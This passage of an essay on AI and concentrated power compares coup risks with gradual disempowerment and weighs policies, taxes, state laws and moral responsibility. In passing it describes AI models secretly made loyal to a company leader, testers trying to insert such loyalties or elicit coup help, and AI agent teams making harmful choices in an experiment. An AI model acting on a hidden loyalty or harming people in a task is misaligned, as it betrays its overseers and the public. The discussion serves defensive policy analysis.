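Hadshar has also discussed these questions on Forethought's podcast with Nora Ammann of ARIA, the British government's research funding agency. Hadshar co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups" and Ammann co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", so they come from opposite sides of the argument. Ammann thinks the most important general cause of power concentration is the undermining of societies' inherited checks and balances.

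Some of those checks are formal, such as courts and elections. Others exist because money and weapons are spread among many people, or because journalists can usually find out what a ministry has done. All of them developed when the people being checked had roughly human abilities. If AI made a few organisations much faster and more capable than everyone else, a court that takes two years to reach a verdict might no longer restrain them. The checks also support one another. When reporters can't work out why a ministry's AI cut off a woman's benefits, her lawyer has less evidence to show the judge, and voters have less information to judge the government by.

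A structural account applies whether or not anyone is seeking power, since a cost-cutting programme can accidentally remove the same check that a president might dismantle on purpose. This kind of account is vaguer than a list of probabilities because it doesn't indicate which check will fail first or who will benefit. But it could improve such a list if forecasters wrote down the checks that constrain each actor and looked for any that constrain more than one.

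Human officials would turn up repeatedly. A regulator's staff enforce the rules that nonplus relies on to restrain AI companies, and civil servants who refuse illegal orders restrain presidents. If a government replaced both groups with AI that obeyed the president, the main check on him would weaken. If the AI came from a company whose leader had secretly made it loyal to himself, the main check on that company would weaken too. A forecaster who had estimated the two risks separately, assuming each time that the officials would still be there, would have been too optimistic about both.

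## What each approach tells governments and companies to do

Someone who fears that a company leader will seize power can recommend auditing the company and training its AI to refuse illegal orders. Critics usually object that structural accounts offer nothing comparable, because nobody can audit an incentive. One way to test this objection is to ask the same four questions about every proposal: who would carry it out, what power they have to do it, how anyone would measure whether it was working, and why those responsible would act if their incentives discouraged it. The last question is the hardest for structural accounts, which hold that actors usually follow their incentives.

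### Measuring and slowing the change

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring it, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and researching how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests.

The proposed measurements are the most practical of the recommendations. Besides labour's share of income, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from that of other capital, how many major company decisions AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. They would also track the complexity of new laws and the use of AI in courts and security forces. A national statistics office could start on some of this next year without objections from powerful people. But tax codes were too complicated for most taxpayers long before AI, so complex laws may not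 be a sign of AI's influence. Counts of AI decisions could also be too low, because a manager who approves 200 AI recommendations a day without reading them might still count as a human decision-maker.

To limit AI's influence, legislatures can require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human work. But the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get round it. An insurer that has to spend $2 on a human check of each quote will probably comply. If the check costs $200, it may hire someone to approve every quote without checking it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

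"Gradual Disempowerment" includes AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests among its ideas for strengthening people's influence. A tenant with a good delegate could answer a 400-page planning proposal overnight, but the council would still need a reason to read her answer. The criticism that structural accounts can't guide action therefore mostly holds for the paper, which has reasonable answers to the first three questions but hardly any to the fourth.

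### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine have a more specific programme, which they summarise as avert, diffuse and democratise. "Avert" means building defences against AI disasters, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Governments would pay for this work through crash programmes like the US one that sped up Covid vaccines. These defences matter for the concentration of power because a frightened government might respond to a disaster by restricting AI to a few laboratories or a single state project. *The Intelligence Curse* treats this as the most likely way to trigger the curse.

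"Diffuse" has the best answer to the fourth question. If people with AI tools can produce things that companies and governments need, those institutions will invest in people out of self-interest. Drago and Laine therefore want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, along with cheap open models that small businesses can adapt using their knowledge of their trade and local area.

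This advice is hard to reconcile with their theory. They argue that people can choose which technologies to build, but that states can't freely choose their structure because those with less effective structures lose out to competitors. But AI developers compete too. Suppose an analyst costs her employer $60,000 a year. A tool that makes her 20% more productive is worth at most about $12,000 to the employer, while a system that does her whole job is worth up to $60,000. Developers who can build only the tool will sell it, but once they can build a system that replaces her, that system has the larger market.

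Drago and Laine expected people working with AI to outperform AI alone for at least a few more years. They cited 2025 figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggesting that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks 80% of the time. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length of task that models complete half the time would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in less than ten months. The 80% mark would come later, and other work may be harder to automate than software, but the time available for this part of the programme looks much shorter than it did.

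They don't expect it to last forever. Later, each person would own AI agents that followed her judgement and earned money for her, and the state would tax her rather than the agents. A plumber whose agent had details of every boiler in town might do well. But if most people's agents ran on the same few models, competition would push their earnings down towards the cost of the computing power, and the owners of that computing power would collect most of the income.

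They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Few companies would lose anything from such a ban today, so it should be easy to pass. However, a human director could still sign whatever an AI recommended.

"Democratise" covers campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures, so that a government using AI can't act faster than the bodies that check it. Drago and Laine also suggest a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies, which would have to pay citizens a fixed percentage, and a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. Legislators could enact all of this, but they won their seats under the campaign finance rules they would have to change. Voters would have to make them act while governments still depended on voters' work and taxes.

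### Bargaining over information

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others gain leverage from AI companies' need for new information. Workers who strike have similar leverage because employers need their labour.

A single reporter has almost no bargaining power. Anyone can copy her article for next to nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the computers to exploit it. Vincent and colleagues propose that producers pool their work in organisations they trust, which would negotiate payment and limits on how companies use it. Competition authorities would first have to confirm that this wasn't an illegal cartel. Researchers would also need better ways to estimate how much a set of data improves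 a model, so that both sides could tell whether a price was fair.

Companies might agree because they want reliable new material, and people who share in the gains have more reason to supply it. This answers the fourth question, but only for people whose information AI companies want. A newspaper with reporters in 50 towns can withhold its reporting, but a cleaner or a lorry driver may have very little to withhold. People would also have less leverage if AI systems learned to gather their own facts or to improve without new human work.

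### Taxing AI and sharing the income

If people's work stops giving them leverage, governments could at least replace the income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write and that AI companies already bill for. With a 10% tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so Argentina could tax American AI even with no large AI companies of its own.

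The cloud company running the model would check the count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge for that type of model, an idea borrowed from how Norway taxes oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model had generated its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the first two methods works yet. A business that ran an open model on its own machines would also escape the tax unless governments tracked advanced chips.

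Governments short of money have a reason to want a new tax, but the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, because a market the size of the European Union is harder to pressure.

A more serious problem is that they would tax final consumers and exempt sales to businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A student who asked a chatbot about her essay would pay the tax, while an insurer that replaced 500 clerks with the same model would not. That may be sound tax policy, but it would raise no money directly when a company replaces workers with AI.

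Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare token taxes with other ways of sharing the gains. They assume that AI remains under human control. They argue that once AI can do every essential job, software will be abundant, but computers and robots will be scarce. As in Restrepo's model, almost all income would eventually go to the owners of that hardware. The share going to AI software might jump at first but would later fall towards zero.

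Suppose hardware owners receive $900 billion of a country's income, workers $80 billion and the owners of AI software $20 billion. A 50% tax on income from AI software would raise $10 billion, while the same tax on income from hardware would raise $450 billion.

This is why Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax can reduce inequality at first but does least in the long run. The two best policies are universal basic capital, which gives everyone an unsellable right to part of the income from capital, and a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital income. Selling permits to build robots and computers, and sharing out the proceeds, would work much like a capital tax but be harder to evade, because companies would pay before they built anything. Taxes on consumption, land and energy have weaker or less certain effects. The policies rank much the same if some essential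 work still requires people, but workers then keep a lasting share of income, so the choice of tax matters less.

These results come from a simplified framework, not from data, and they concern income inequality rather than power. Two countries might each pay every citizen $30,000 a year. In one, parliament votes on the payment annually. In the other, citizens own the shares in their own names, and the government would have to win in court to take them. The second arrangement protects people better, but only as long as the government obeys the courts.

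Neither arrangement makes a government depend on its people again. Norway's fund has served citizens who already controlled their government, but in a country without such control, a fund could become another source of money for the ruler. Growiec and colleagues also expect owners to resist by moving capital abroad and lobbying for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. They discuss a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, since a company can move a data centre more easily than its customers.

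### Rules for people who might seize power

Davidson and colleagues are much more precise about who should do what. Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone give a model a secret loyalty. Independent auditors should check for such loyalties and have access to the training data and ideally the code. Security must work even against a company's most senior executives. For example, a developer could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that others could detect later tampering. Governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup.

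Progress is also easier to measure here. Testers can try to insert a secret loyalty or get a model to help with a coup, and count how often they succeed. The count would miss some cases, because a single conversation about winning over a senator may look the same whether the user is a lobbyist or a plotter. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want companies to keep records and review patterns of use over time.

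Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have reason to accept these rules "behind the veil of ignorance", that is, if they didn't know who would be in a position to seize power. A sitting president does know, so this is more a moral argument than a prediction. Rivalry is a better reason to expect support, because the president doesn't want an army that secretly obeys a company, and the company doesn't want a president who can ignore the law. Davidson and colleagues add that many potential coup leaders may be opportunists who would act only if it were easy, and that a government can't change its contract with an AI supplier on its own. These protections would be weakest if the president and the leading company were already allies.

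Three American states have passed laws that bind large AI developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, imposes four main duties on developers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). They must publish a plan for managing the risks of their most advanced models, publish a report before releasing a new one, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an immediate risk of death.

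New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's plans and reports as identical to California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028.

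These laws do well on the first three questions, since a regulator can easily tell whether a report arrived within 72 hours. They are weaker on the incentive to comply, because California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the top category.

None of the three laws addresses the state's dependence on its citizens. They regulate the companies that develop AI, not the governments that use it, and California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A state could replace its tax inspectors, police officers and judges with AI without reaching either figure, and even a bloodless coup might not reach them. The provision closest to the structural concern is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that could give researchers an alternative to renting from large companies. So far, the law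 only sets up a consortium to work out how to create it, according to AGORA's summary of California SB 53.

### Who should have the most powerful AI

The two approaches conflict most directly over who should have access to AI models. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. If only an intelligence agency has it, criminals can't use it, but the head of that agency has a tool nobody else can match. If anyone can download it, the agency loses that advantage, but criminals can use it too.

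Davidson and colleagues think that giving only one actor access to a dangerous capability is the worst option. They think sharing it among several trusted bodies, such as auditors, safety institutes and legislators from every major party, can keep both risks fairly low. How widely to share depends on the capability. AI that gives good political or strategic advice should usually be public, so that no leader has a monopoly on it. People who protect critical systems should get hacking tools first, and military research should stay restricted, with oversight from more than one branch of government.

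Drago and Laine put more trust in wide release, if defences improve quickly enough. They oppose a single national AI project because it would put the technology and much of the economy under one authority. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a project would make a coup easier, but accept that it might be necessary to prevent a reckless race or the theft of dangerous models. Which policy is safer depends largely on whether defences can keep up with attackers, and that may differ for software and biological weapons.

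Wide release can also work against the structural aim of keeping people needed. If a free model lets 10,000 small firms do without accountants, the accountants still lose their jobs, even though no single AI company collects all the profit. Open access might therefore make a coup less likely while speeding up gradual disempowerment. Vincent and colleagues add that how much anyone gains from an open model depends on their capital. An investment fund with 100,000 chips can do far more with it than a public library.

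Structural remedies can make a coup easier. A government that sells permits for every new robot and computer can raise money for its citizens, but it can also refuse permits to companies that support the opposition. Anyone who proposes such a scheme needs to know who might control the permit office in ten years. People rank actors to try to answer questions like this.

### Measures that serve both

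Some rules would help against both a coup and a slow loss of influence. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against a rebellion. The rule would deny a president a robot army for use at home, and rulers would still depend, as the shah of Iran did, on soldiers who can refuse an order.

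It also does unusually well on the four questions. A legislature could pass it and write it into weapons contracts. Inspectors could count the armed systems based at home and the officers who would have to consent to their use. Each party would have reason to support it out of fear of the other. Most importantly, a country that adopted it would give up little in competition with other states, because it could still use the weapons against foreign armies. The selection argument therefore hardly applies. Enforcement is the weak point, because a ruler could describe protesters as foreign agents or quickly convert delivery drones into weapons.

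Requiring government AI to put the law above the head of government would also serve both purposes, especially if the AI came from several suppliers. But it wouldn't give anyone a reason to pass good laws, and a lawful government could still close schools.

Governments could also publish how many police officers, judges and senior officials they still employ, and which of their decisions AI now makes. Forecasters could use this information to estimate how many people a would-be dictator would need to win over, and citizens could see how much their government still needs them.

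### Who is obliged to act

If a harm has no culprit, it may seem that nobody has a duty to prevent it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave an influential answer to this moral objection in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011.

Iris Marion Young's main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. She buys a car so she can live further from her job, and finally finds a flat she can afford. But the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and she has spent her savings on the car. She may become homeless even though the developer, the landlord and her employer have all obeyed the law and may have treated her politely.

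Young thought it was a mistake to search for the guilty party in such cases. She distinguished liability, which involves blame for a past wrong, from a responsibility that people share because their ordinary actions help keep an unjust process going. This responsibility concerns the future, and people meet it by joining with others to change the process. How much someone should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act.

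Applied to AI, Young's account gives a finance minister a large share of responsibility because of her power, and shareholders in AI companies a share because they benefit. Young held that victims share responsibility as well, and workers who might lose their jobs have the strongest interest in change. Unions and professional associations have a share because their members can already act together. An engineer who automates an office may have done nothing wrong, but she should still support colleagues who press for better rules.

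Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected to Young's refusal to blame people. She argued that people who have a duty to act and do nothing for years become guilty of that failure. Otherwise, they could neglect the duty forever without having done wrong. Young had accepted that others may criticise such people, but she feared that blame would make them defensive and set off a hunt for scapegoats.

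Nussbaum seems right, at least about people with a lot of power. A minister who overlooks the problem in 2026 can plausibly say that nobody knows whether it is real, but one who had received ten annual reports showing that the state needed its citizens less each year and was treating them worse could not. Maeve McKeown, another political theorist, similarly argues that some structural injustices persist because powerful agents who could change them choose not to. Those agents deserve blame even though they did not design the structure.

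Another criticism is that a duty shared by millions is easy for each of them to ignore. Young's four considerations help people compare their shares of the duty, but don't specify what anyone should do. Giving the job to a particular person would help, just as teams of AI agents in the experiment made fewer harmful choices once one of them was in charge of safety. A parliament could make one official responsible for tracking how far the government still depends on its citizens, and require ministers to answer the official's reports within a fixed time.
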